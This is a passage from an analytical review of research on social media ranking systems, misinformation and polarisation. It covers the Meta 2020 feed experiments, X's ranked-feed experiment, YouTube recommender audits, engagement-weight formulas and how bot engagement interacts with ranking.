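Another experiment removed reshared posts from the Facebook feeds of 23,000 people (Princeton SPIA, 2023). They saw 30.6% less content from untrustworthy sources, but political news fell by more than half because people got most of it through reshares. Participants knew less about recent news afterwards, and their attitudes did not measurably change. So human resharing brought both untrustworthy posts and more reliable news into Facebook feeds.

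Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, ranked posts from politically like-minded friends, Pages and Groups lower in the feeds of half of 23,377 users. This cut those sources' share of what participants saw from 53.7% to 36.2%. The share from sources on the other political side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because much of the replacement material was neutral. Participants were more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, so their preferences partly offset the change in ranking.

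Nyhan and colleagues detected no change in any of their eight main measures of attitudes, including belief in false claims. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, a shift that would move someone in the middle of the range past about 5% of other people. They also found no significant effect in any of 272 tests on particular groups of users, such as strong partisans.

| Change to Facebook feeds | Share of posts from untrustworthy sources | Time on Facebook | Political attitudes |
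|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | up 69% | down about 21% | no detectable effect |
| No reshared posts | down 31% | down about 5% | no detectable effect |
| Fewer like-minded sources | down about 28% | no significant change | no detectable effect |

The experiments started from different estimates of how common untrustworthy sources were. The 28% fall was from 0.76% of views to 0.55%, whereas the summary of the chronological and reshare experiments gives a starting point of 2.6%. The teams probably defined the feed or the sources differently, so the percentage changes are easier to compare than the levels.

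The project also paid some users to leave altogether, which ended each person's exposure to ranking, reshares and bots at once. The main group received $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election, while a comparison group received $25 to stay off for one week. According to Iyer, people who left Facebook knew less about the news, by about 0.10 standard deviations. They became slightly better at telling true statements from misinformation, by 0.04, but this gain was no longer significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Leaving had no significant effect on polarisation. Given these small effects, it is not surprising that reordering the feed for three months had none that the surveys could detect.

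### Was the comparison feed a normal one?

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that Meta changed Facebook's ordinary ranking partway through the experiment in which Guess and colleagues compared it with a chronological feed. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, some of which made untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues did not report these measures.

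Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset of news-link views to estimate how much the measures mattered. They classed news sites as trustworthy or untrustworthy using an outside organisation's ratings and tracked views for a year. The untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in the period from election day, 3 November, to March 2021. They conclude that the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds, and that readers could wrongly infer that Facebook's everyday ranking limits misinformation.

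The chronological feed's untrustworthy share was 69% higher than the ranked feed's. If the measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, that share would have been 1.32 times as high without them (1/0.76), and the chronological feed's share would still have been 28% higher than under ordinary ranking. If the measures applied only to the 51 of 91 days that fell on or after 3 November, the gap would be about 46%. By this rough estimate, accounting for the critique shrinks the gap a good deal but does not reverse it.

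The calculation has weaknesses. Bagchi and colleagues rated news sites, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from sources with strikes, and a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden part of the effect of Facebook's emergency measures. Facebook was also introducing such measures before the election, so the ranking may have been unusual throughout the study. Guess and colleagues had written in their paper that results might differ if the comparison were another ranking system, but that caution applies less well to a system that changed during the study.

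The critique also adds evidence that ranking can change exposure. If Bagchi and colleagues are right, Facebook reduced the untrustworthy share of news views across the platform by about a quarter by adjusting its own system. Courthouse News quotes one of them, the sociologist Anthony Paik, as saying that companies can limit misinformation this way but may lack the financial incentive. The critics point out that platforms need not publicly register changes to their ranking, as academics do with their plans before an experiment. The public still does not know the exact timing or effect of most of the 63 measures.

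### Removing posts from untrustworthy sources

Olivier Bergeron-Boutin of the University of California, Berkeley, led a fourth feed experiment from the 2020 project, published in *Science Advances* in July 2026. It removed posts from untrustworthy sources, those with two or more strikes, for half of its more than 15,000 volunteers. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), a trade-press report, puts the reduction in exposure at about 70%. It also reports that average daily views of such posts fell from 5.6 to 2.6 among Facebook participants and from 22.9 to 10.6 among Instagram participants, both drops of about 54%. The 70% may refer to a different measure, such as the reduction for a typical user, since a few heavy users can dominate an average.

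The researchers found no significant effect on either platform for any of ten outcomes, including belief in false claims, polarisation and trust in the media. They also found none among the people who had seen the most untrustworthy content, though those estimates were less precise.

The team also measured exposure to untrustworthy sources across all adult US accounts, 231 million on Facebook and 200 million on Instagram. These sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. About 53 million Facebook accounts, or 23%, received 80% of the exposure. For the most exposed 2.5% of Facebook users, untrustworthy sources made up at least 14% of what they saw.

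Most of the exposure came from sources that users had chosen to follow, and less from recommendations or reshares. The count does not show how users came to follow those sources, so it cannot establish that they were mainly responsible. If Facebook suggested some of those sources, the platform contributed to exposure counted as the user's choice.

Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), praises the experiment in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) but argues that people will overstate its findings. The participants' attitudes had formed over decades, and for three months the experiment removed about three of the 250 posts each of them saw on Facebook every day. The emergency measures had already reduced misinformation in everybody's feed, so the experiment tested the effect of removing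 more.

Rizoiu's strongest point is that the researchers could remove only sources that fact-checkers had flagged twice. Meta's partners published roughly 300 US fact-checks in January 2020, and matching software extended their verdicts to other posts. For COVID-19 vaccines, by one estimate, misleading posts that nobody had flagged had 46 times the overall impact of those that fact-checkers had flagged. The unflagged group can include accurate articles from respected outlets, such as the Chicago Tribune story about a doctor's death after vaccination. The finding that exposure was rare therefore applies only to sources that fact-checkers had already flagged.

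Meta could not easily repeat the experiment in the United States because it has ended the fact-checking programme there that produced the strikes. The researchers warn that exposure to problematic content could now rise considerably. Their results give little guidance on the effects of such a rise, because the experiment removed additional material from feeds that Meta was already moderating.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

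All the Meta experiments took something away from established Facebook or Instagram users. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested what happens when people start using a ranked feed. In 2023 X let users choose between the ranked "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab, so the researchers could run an experiment without the company's cooperation. They paid US users, through the polling firm YouGov, to stay on a randomly assigned tab for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had previously been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one.

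People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked feed became more conservative on policy and current events than those who stayed on the chronological feed, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions on these topics (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). People who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological feed ended up with the same views as those who stayed on the ranked feed. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change in either case.

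| | Stayed chronological | Moved to ranked | Stayed ranked | Moved to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of priorities matching Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

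After seven weeks, people new to the ranked feed gave answers much like those of people who had used it all along. This would be expected if ranking had already shifted its regular users and they did not shift back after it was switched off. Switching ranking off had an estimated effect of 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a margin of error of about 0.04, calculated from the p-value of 0.45. A full reversal of 0.12 is well outside that range.

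Gauthier and colleagues also compared the content of the two feeds, using a browser extension that some participants installed to capture the first 100 posts in each. The average post had 13,212 likes in the ranked feed and 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organisations posted 11.3% of the ranked feed and 26.7% of the chronological feed, while political activists posted 27.3% of the ranked feed and 21.5% of the chronological feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts about 3%.

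Gauthier and colleagues point to the accounts people followed to explain why switching ranking off had no effect. People who moved to the ranked feed were more likely to start following conservative activists. Their "Following" tab then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the tab of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. Anyone who later returned to the chronological feed would keep seeing posts from those accounts.

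The least certain claim is that ranking changed people's opinions by changing whom they followed. Random assignment shows that ranking changed both, but not that the new follows changed the opinions. Ranking raised the share of people who followed a conservative account by only 3.7 percentage points, which seems too little to explain the whole shift in opinion. Posts in the ranked feed may instead have persuaded people directly, and those people may have kept their new opinions after the posts stopped.

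Participants who had already chosen the chronological feed were also older and more often had a degree. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such characteristics, but they accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could explain part of the asymmetry. The researchers also relied mostly on self-reports to check whether participants had stayed on their assigned feed. In a smaller group whose settings they could observe, 89% had stayed on it.

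In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, calls the findings complementary to the Meta results. He suggests that the ranking promotes whatever attracts attention, which happened to be conservative content in that period, so the same system might push opinion another way in another country. If he is right, the company can be a cause of the shift without intending it.

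Gauthier and colleagues studied political opinion on one platform in the summer of 2023, and did not test whether people saw or believed more false claims. Their experiment is relevant to misinformation mainly because it shows that an effect of ranking can persist after the ranking is switched off.

### Why removing a cause may not undo its effect

Gauthier and colleagues' result means that ranking's contribution can be defined in two ways. One compares today's platform with a platform on which ranking had never existed, and the other compares it with the same platform if ranking were switched off now. Experiments that remove ranking for existing users estimate only the effect of switching it off, although critics and platforms often cite them as evidence about the first comparison.

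Suppose a user follows 100 accounts, none of which regularly posts low-credibility content. Over three years, the ranked feed leads the user to follow 50 more, ten of which do. If an experimenter then switches the user to a chronological feed, posts from those ten accounts keep arriving, and may become more common if ranking had been pushing some of them down. The experimenter would find that ranking adds nothing to the user's exposure to low-credibility content, or reduces it, even though the user would never have followed the ten accounts without ranking.

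Counting posts by source is misleading in the same way. The user chose to follow all ten accounts, so the count attributes every post from them to the user. In the 2020 data, most exposure to untrustworthy content came from followed sources, and the same process could have produced some of it. How much is unclear because the reported figures don't cover how users found those sources.

To judge X's responsibility for opinions in 2023, one would compare them with opinions in a world that never had the ranking. A regulator deciding whether to order a chronological feed instead needs to know what happens when the ranking is switched off. On X, that comparison suggests existing users' opinions would change little within seven weeks. New users might benefit more, because they have not yet followed accounts that the ranking introduced to them.

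This explanation for the Meta results remains a hypothesis. If it is right, people who joined Facebook recently, and so had less time to accumulate such accounts, should respond more when the feed changes. Nyhan and colleagues found no evidence that their results varied with the number of years since a participant joined. Few of their participants may have been new in 2020, so the test is weak, and they call for experiments on new users. They also note that they reduced like-minded content, rather than increasing it, for ethical reasons, and that increasing it might raise polarisation more than reducing it lowers polarisation. Until someone runs a switch-on experiment on Facebook, the lack of effects there could mean either that ranking had little influence on attitudes or that its earlier influence persisted.

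### What changing some users' feeds leaves out

Every experiment described here lasted between six weeks and three months, except Twitter's holdout, which Huszár and colleagues used to study reach, not opinions. Effects that take years or more than one election campaign to develop would not appear in experiments this short. Most of the Meta experiments took place in the last weeks of a bitter presidential contest, when many people had already made up their minds.

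Spillover limits all of these experiments. In the 2020 experiments, participants with chronological feeds had friends whose feeds were still ranked, and what those friends read and reshared affected what the participants saw. Iyer notes that removing this influence might require changing the feeds of many more people. One way would be to switch whole towns or countries at random, so that most of a participant's contacts changed feed too. A platform-wide change would also give creators a reason to post different things, an effect that no experiment on a few thousand readers can capture.

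The direction of the error depends on whether ranking promotes or suppresses a kind of post. If ranking promotes it, spillover also brings more of those posts to the chronological group, so the experiment understates ranking's contribution. If ranking suppresses it, as Facebook's apparently did with posts from untrustworthy sources in 2020, the chronological group's friends see and reshare fewer of those posts than they would on a fully chronological platform, so the experiment understates how much ranking reduced people's exposure to them.

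Studies of changes that a company makes for everyone include these effects but have no untreated users for comparison. Two examples are *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), which was conducted from outside the company, and the study by Bagchi and colleagues that produced the 24% estimate. Such estimates can mix the effect of the ranking change with the effects of whatever else happened at the time, such as an election or a shift in what publishers posted.

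Even an exact measure of exposure would be weak evidence about belief. Bergeron-Boutin's team cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by more than half and found no change in belief in false claims. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) used observational data from two large surveys, one covering the 2020 election and the other the COVID-19 pandemic. Each survey questioned the same Americans repeatedly and tracked their online activity. The statistical models separated changes within each person over time from differences between people. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

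The two studies rule out less than they seem to. Garrett measured how much people used each platform, and most users see little from untrustworthy sources, so the average could hide harm to a heavily exposed minority. The experiment in *Science Advances* did look at heavy consumers, but only for sources that Meta had already caught. By contrast, Jaidka and colleagues reduced susceptibility to misinformation on X by hiding posts from political leaders. They chose posts by author, whether or not the author had any strikes, so they could also remove misleading claims that a fact-checking system had missed.

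## Does ranking distort what people want, or pass it on?

Experiments that switch ranking on or off show that it changes what people see. But a ranking system learns from what users click, reply to and follow, so if a feed fills with provocative posts, the platform can say that its users wanted them. If that is right, much of the effect attributed to ranking in these experiments should be attributed to the people whose choices trained the system.

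Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from people's behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. The platforms' defence relies on revealed preferences, and there is a reasonable case for this. People may tell a researcher whatever sounds respectable, whereas clicking on something takes up their time. But people also click on things they regret and reply to things they hate.

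### The exposure funnel

Facebook's own researchers made the best-known case in defence of ranking. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) studied 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. Between July 2014 and January 2015, they counted the serious news stories that each user's friends shared, the ones that appeared on the user's screen, and the ones the user clicked, a sequence often called the exposure funnel. Friends' shares created 3.8 billion chances to see a story, which led to 903 million exposures and 59 million clicks.

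*Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015), a summary for Facebook's research site, gives figures for how much of the news at each stage was "cross-cutting", meaning that it appealed mainly to people on the other political side.

| Cross-cutting share of news | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the user's friends | 23% | 34% |
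| Shown in the feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked | 20% | 29% |

For liberals, the share falls by 25 points from top to bottom. Having like-minded friends accounts for 22 of those points, ranking for 1 and clicking for 2. Bakshy and colleagues concluded that friends matter most and that individual choice limits exposure to opposing views more than ranking does. They wrote that the power to see the other side "lies first and foremost with individuals".

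Their more careful estimates support the comparison between choice and ranking only for conservatives. After ranking, conservatives were 5% less likely to see a cross-cutting story than a congenial one, and liberals were 8% less likely. Conservatives were then 17% less likely to click on a cross-cutting story they saw, and liberals 6% less likely. The click estimates allow for a story's position, because people click less on stories lower down the feed and the ranking decides the position. For liberals, therefore, ranking did slightly more than choice. (An editorial blurb in *Science*, which published the study, gives 15% for ranking and 70% for clicks, which do not match the paper.)

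The funnel also divides the credit in only one order, with friends first, ranking second and clicks last. A single order can make a cause look small, as in the worked example with bots, ranking and resharing. Friends must share a story before Facebook can rank it, but earlier clicks had already shaped the ranking, and Facebook had suggested some of the friends.

In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), Messing accepts that the conclusion he wrote in 2015 ignored the possible influence of friend recommendations. He still thinks that ranking itself has little effect, and disputes a later study on this point. *Asymmetric Ideological Segregation In Exposure To Political News on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) used data on 208 million US users during the 2020 election to measure segregation on a scale from 0, where liberals and conservatives see the same news,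 to 1, where they see entirely separate news. Segregation was higher in the news users saw than in the news they could have seen, and higher still in the news they engaged with. Most of the misinformation that Meta's fact-checkers had identified was in a part of the news that only conservatives consumed.

Messing objects that the rise at the ranking stage appears only when researchers group stories by website. Suppose liberals share one YouTube video and conservatives another. YouTube's audience looks mixed when stories are grouped by website. If the feed then shows fewer YouTube links, measured segregation rises because a mixed-looking site drops out, even though each video's audience is as divided as before. When González-Bailón and colleagues compared individual stories, segregation was the same before and after ranking. Messing adds that this average combines a slight increase for stories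 from users and Pages with a decrease for stories from Groups.

Messing seems to be right about the measurement, since the 2023 paper itself warns that grouping by website understates segregation. But even if ranking adds nothing to what a user's connections supply, the platform may have helped to form those connections, as happened in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X. Lazer told Northeastern Global News that Pages and Groups drive much of the segregation, more than posts passing between users (*Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*). Facebook recommends both Pages and Groups to its users, and neither funnel study measured how much those recommendations contributed to the segregation.

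### Research accounts that copy real viewers

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the recommender's effect from the viewer's. Their "counterfactual bots" are software-controlled research accounts that watch videos but post nothing, so they do not belong in estimates of how much content bots share.

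Earlier researchers sent scripted accounts to follow YouTube's recommendations and recorded where they led. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that this method cannot show what the recommender causes. Even if the accounts reached partisan videos, a person who ignored the recommendations might have ended up with equally partisan ones.

They started from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022 and selected 125 histories of 120 videos each. They deliberately chose 93 histories dominated by far-right channels, although these made up only 1.12% of those available. For each history, four logged-in accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same data about each account. One account then watched the 60 videos the real person had watched next. Another always took the top sidebar recommendation, a third picked at random from the sidebar,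 and a fourth picked at random from the homepage.

The method credits the viewer with the difference between the real path and the recommended path:

preference = partisanship of the real viewer's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos.

Suppose neutral videos score 0 and the real viewer's next 60 videos average 0.15. If the account that follows recommendations averages 0.05, the formula assigns the difference, 0.10, to the viewer's preference.

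For all three ways of following recommendations, real viewers on average watched more partisan videos than YouTube suggested. This gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in a person's history. In another experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the earlier history was short or long, but lasted longer on the homepage. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommendations had, if anything, a moderating effect.

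This is good evidence that in 2021 and 2022 YouTube did not generally pull passive viewers towards the extremes. It is weaker evidence about how to divide responsibility, because the accounts that follow recommendations remove the viewer's choices but keep the recommender. Testing the effect of removing the recommender would require observing the same person on a version of YouTube without recommendations. A viewer who never searches and always clicks the most partisan of 30 suggestions might have watched none of those videos without the suggestions, yet the formula attributes the whole gap to the viewer. If so, the viewer's choices and the recommendations would both be necessary, and removing either would have a large effect.

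The test would be difficult to repeat. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) note in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* that YouTube has withdrawn the data access that made such studies common.

### What users say about the posts that ranking chose

Another way to test the defence is to ask users. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets each person's ranked feed would have shown, and the researchers also collected the first ten from the person's chronological feed. Participants rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

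Participants preferred the ranked tweets by only 0.06 standard deviations, less than we would expect if ranking passed on what people want. Among political tweets, they liked the ranked ones less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked political tweets expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations). Across all topics, the ranked feed contained more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, and its political tweets made participants feel worse about those opponents. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with a ranked feed, so for politics, what kept people on Twitter differed from what they said they wanted.

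Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets each person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Tweets attacking the other side were about as common as in the ranked feed. A platform that followed stated preferences would thus remove some hostility but reinforce people's existing loyalties. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and civil tweets from opponents may have been rare among them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

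Efstratiou and colleagues analysed the same data to see which accounts ranking favoured. They matched 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones. Elon Musk's tweets appeared in 94 of the 376 chronological feeds and 179 of the ranked ones. Right-leaning accounts gained exposure under ranking, even in Democrats' feeds. That gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Musk replied to it or retweeted it.

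They conclude that right-leaning accounts probably gained because of how they behaved and who noticed them, not because of their politics. However, if Musk's attention was one of the ways right-leaning accounts gained an advantage, adjusting for it hides part of the effect under study. An owner's replies also don't reflect the preferences of the people reading the feed, so the platforms' defence doesn't cover this part of ranking's effect.

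*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment that compared recommendations based on what people actually chose with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted to choose. People were more likely to follow the recommendations based on their actual choices, and enjoyed the content more. But they did not feel better off, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. If this holds for social media, closely following users' actual choices might not even serve the company in the long run.

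The two kinds of preference can also lead to very different feeds. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, compared feeds ranked by users' chosen values with feeds ranked by engagement. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.06, which means the two feeds would put a random pair of posts in the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

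### Posts that people answer but do not value

The gap might come from particular kinds of engagement. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Participants completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and independence, and installed an extension that collected their feeds. A language model trained on human judgments labelled the values each post expressed. The study compared how participants ranked their own values with how those values ranked in the posts they saw and reacted to. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and −1 means they are reversed.

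Posts from the accounts people followed broadly matched their values (correlation 0.30). But among those posts, the ones X was more likely to put in the "For You" feed tended to express values contrary to the users' own (correlation −0.15).

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
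| Posts that X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions, but in the 2023 code a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to posts they object to, X treats the replies as signs of interest and shows them more such posts, and they reply again. Michael Bernstein, the senior researcher, says in Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) that people engage out of both agreement and anger, but "the platforms misinterpret it all as a kind of desire".

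The evidence for this loop is thin. The personal engagement data contain 961 labelled reactions from 149 people, so if 6.8% of those were replies, the analysis rests on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say their findings are consistent with the explanation but that it still needs a causal test. They also appear to have estimated how strongly X amplified each value across all participants together. If so, the negative correlation shows that X promoted values many participants rank low, such as tradition and conformity, but not that each person's feed adapted to that person's angry replies. In Gault (2026), *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, Epstein raises another possibility, that X simply has more right-wing content. A planned repeat of the study again found misalignment for Democrats (−0.20), but it found a slight match for Republicans (0.04).

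An audit with AI agents provides a partial check, because its accounts, like the YouTube research accounts, published nothing, not even replies. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election. A language model controlled each account according to one of 14 personas, which the researchers based on census data and a survey of political types. For each post, the model could like it, follow the author, read the replies or ignore it.

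Across more than 200,000 exposures, the ranked feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed. Left-leaning posts gained no significant exposure overall, and right-leaning personas saw fewer of them under ranking. Changing an account's stated age, gender or location while keeping its behaviour the same made little difference on average, though it changed the feeds of some personas.

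So X can amplify toxic posts to an account that has never written an angry reply. That weakens the idea that users see such posts because of their own behavior, but replies may still play a role. X also learns from other people's reactions, and opening a post's replies may count as interest. The agents' tastes come from a language model imitating a type of person, and real people of that type may like or follow different things.

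### What Li and Gao changed in X's formula

None of these audits could change X's ranking, so none could show which part of it matters. Li and Gao rebuilt a simplified version from the 2023 code and changed one step, where X combines predicted reactions into a score:

score = 13.5 × P(reply) + 1.0 × P(repost) + 0.5 × P(like) + …,

where P is the predicted chance of each reaction. They included quote posts with a weight of 2.0, which they chose themselves because X had published none.

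Suppose the system predicts a 3% chance of a reply to one post, a 2% chance of a repost and a 5% chance of a like. Its score is 0.405 + 0.02 + 0.025 = 0.45. Another post has a 1% chance of a reply, a 15% chance of a repost and a 33% chance of a like, so its score is 0.135 + 0.15 + 0.165, which is also 0.45. The formula ranks them equally, although the first should draw three times as many replies. Li and Gao call this "engagement fungibility", because enough likes can make up for missing replies.

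They argue that this helps unreliable sources. In their view, replies and quotes are signs of thought because they require people to read and write, while liking and reposting take one click. In a collection of 40 million posts about the 2024 US election, they compared posts with the same total engagement. Replies made up 33% of the replies, reposts and quotes on posts linking to low-credibility sites, compared with 46% on posts linking to mainstream news.

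To test the argument, Li and Gao trained a neural network, of the type X used, to predict replies, reposts, likes and quotes from 18 facts about a post and its author, such as the author's follower count and the text's length. The simulation gives a post with the median score about 101 exposures and a post with twice that score about 202. Random draws then determine how many reactions those exposures produce. Li and Gao set three parameters so that the simulated reply counts resembled the real ones, then kept those parameters fixed while changing the scoring rule.

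The simulation reproduced several real patterns well. Among posts with a credibility label, low-credibility posts received 22.1% of simulated exposure, compared with 20.6% of real impressions. But the simulation is a simple model of X. Its predictions are the same for every viewer, so feeds are not personalized, and reposts do not bring a post new viewers. The results therefore describe how ranking distributes exposure before people pass anything on.

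Li and Gao first tried 2,083 ways of changing the weights. By their measure, 74.3% of these made things worse, and only 1% achieved at least half the improvement of the rule they later proposed. Ignoring likes and reposts achieved 6.9% of that improvement. This is probably because replies, on their averages, already supply more than four-fifths of a typical score, so dropping the other signals changes little. The most effective set of weights counted only quote posts, which would produce a very different feed. X's published weights of August 2026 cut the value of a reply to 5.0 and gave a quote the same value. In the simulation, this change had no significant effect on low-credibility posts.

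Their own solution is a gate that multiplies a post's score by a number between 0 and 1, depending on its predicted replies and quotes. With the threshold set at 1, a post with no predicted replies or quotes keeps 12% of its score. A post keeps half its score if its weighted replies and quotes add up to 1, which takes about a 7% chance of a reply if no quotes are predicted. If they add up to 2, it keeps 88%. So likes and reposts can raise a post much only if people are also likely to reply to it or quote it.

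Thresholds between 1 and 2 cut the low-credibility posts' share of exposure by 5% to 8% in relative terms. The published changes imply that these posts began with roughly 44% of the exposure in this test, so the gate would leave them with 40% to 42%.

### What "narrowing the gap" means here

Li and Gao say the gate "narrows the gap" between low- and high-credibility posts. They define the gap as the average exposure of low-credibility posts minus that of high-credibility posts, and count any fall in this number as narrowing. But the number was already negative, so a fall makes the difference in exposure larger. On the real platform, the average low-credibility post in their data received about a third as many impressions as the average high-credibility one, and in the simulation it received 37% as many.

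If high-credibility posts average 100 exposures and low-credibility posts 37, the gap (low minus high) is −63. If a new rule changes the averages to 105 and 34, the gap becomes −71. Li and Gao would call this narrower, although the two averages have moved further apart. The 74.3% of reweightings that "widen" the gap shifted exposure towards low-credibility posts, bringing the two averages closer to equal.

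Anyone who wants people to see less from unreliable sources can still welcome a rule that requires replies. But the paper's title is about why misinformation spreads faster, and low-credibility posts had no exposure advantage in its data. Even among posts with the same total engagement, the rebuilt system gave low-credibility posts lower scores on average, 3.9 against 4.4. The simulation supports a narrower claim, that these posts received more exposure than they would have under the reply rule.

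The gate would also do little about the most widely seen posts. Li and Gao report that at least 98% of posts in the top fifth stay there under the gate, which they present as an advantage because the feed loses no engagement. But the top tenth of posts in their data received 98% of all impressions, so a rumour that reaches millions of people is almost certainly in that group.

The gate does not find false claims either. Li and Gao had a language model rate 400 posts without telling it how reliable the sources were, and the gate lowered the posts rated misleading slightly less than the others. They got a similar result for 851 posts with Community Notes (corrections written by volunteers on X), nearly all of which called the post misleading. Adding a small penalty from a text classifier made the gate lower misleading posts more, but they trained that classifier on only the 400 rated posts.

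### Do replies show thought or anger?

Li and Gao's gate rewards posts that draw replies, while Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies steer people towards posts they object to. Both teams could be right, because writing an angry reply also takes effort. They also measured different things. A report from a reliable newspaper can still offend a reader's values, so a gate that favours replies might improve the sources in a feed and also make it more provocative.

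The evidence that replies show thought is indirect. Li and Gao found that replies made up more of the engagement on longer posts and on posts by better-known authors, but well-known people also attract more arguments. Posts with angry or disgusted language leaned only slightly towards reposts. Li and Gao's Community Notes result fits Epstein's account better, since misleading posts that volunteers had corrected got a smaller share of their engagement from likes and reposts than similar posts did. Some of the replies may also have been corrections.

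Replies correcting the false name in the Southport case would also have helped the post pass the gate. Neither team analysed what the replies said. A stronger test would sort replies into agreement, objection and questions, then check which kinds lead the system to show a person more similar posts.

For now, a reply is weak evidence of what its writer wanted to see. An angry reply reflects the same preference as it did in 2023, but X now gives it less than half the weight when ranking posts.

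## What happens when bots, ranking and people act on one another?

A ranking system can use a reply as data whether a person or a program wrote it. An operator with a few dozen fake accounts may therefore be able to change what strangers see without persuading anybody, because the system counts the fake engagement as popularity and shows the post to more people. Those people's real reactions then train the system on what to show next. People who post also notice which posts spread and write more like them. In these loops, a person often sees a post only because bots, ranking and other people acted together, so their separate effects cannot simply be added.

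### Fake engagement that passes for popularity

Suppose a platform shows a new post to 1,000 strangers, and 1% of them reply. In each later round, it shows the post to 100 people for every reply in the round before. The first ten replies bring another 1,000 viewers, who write ten more, and the audience stays at 1,000 a round. Now suppose an operator adds 30 fake replies in the first round. The system counts 40 replies and shows the post to 4,000 people, who write 40 genuine replies, so the audience stays at 4,000 a round even though the bots have stopped. Over the five rounds after the first, the post gets 20,000 views instead of 5,000.

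If the platform set the audience by the percentage of viewers who replied, the fake replies would still bring 4,000 viewers in the next round. The reply rate would then fall back to 1% and the audience to 1,000, for a total of 8,000 views. The same 30 replies would add 3,000 views under this rule, compared with 15,000 under the other. Counting posts by account type would miss the bots, since they posted nothing of their own.

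Fake engagement can also influence readers directly. Avram, Micallef and colleagues (2020), in *Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation*, found that people using a simulated news feed were more vulnerable to low-credibility content when they could see how many likes and shares each post had. A chronological feed would stop fake likes from affecting the ranking, but readers would still see the inflated numbers. Language models could fake conversations as well as numbers. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* summarises a warning about "synthetic consensus", in which many AI-run personas create the impression that everybody is saying the same thing.

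Bots can also target trending lists. If a list favors sudden growth, 200 accounts that all post a previously unused phrase within ten minutes may push it above a topic that grows from 10,000 posts to 11,000. *Detecting FIMI*, a paper on tools for spotting foreign information manipulation, cites earlier research in which bots hijacked trending topics and made campaigns look like grassroots movements. That research shows the tactic exists, but not how many views it adds. In the Southport case, ordinary users' mentions may have been enough to put the false name on X's trending list.

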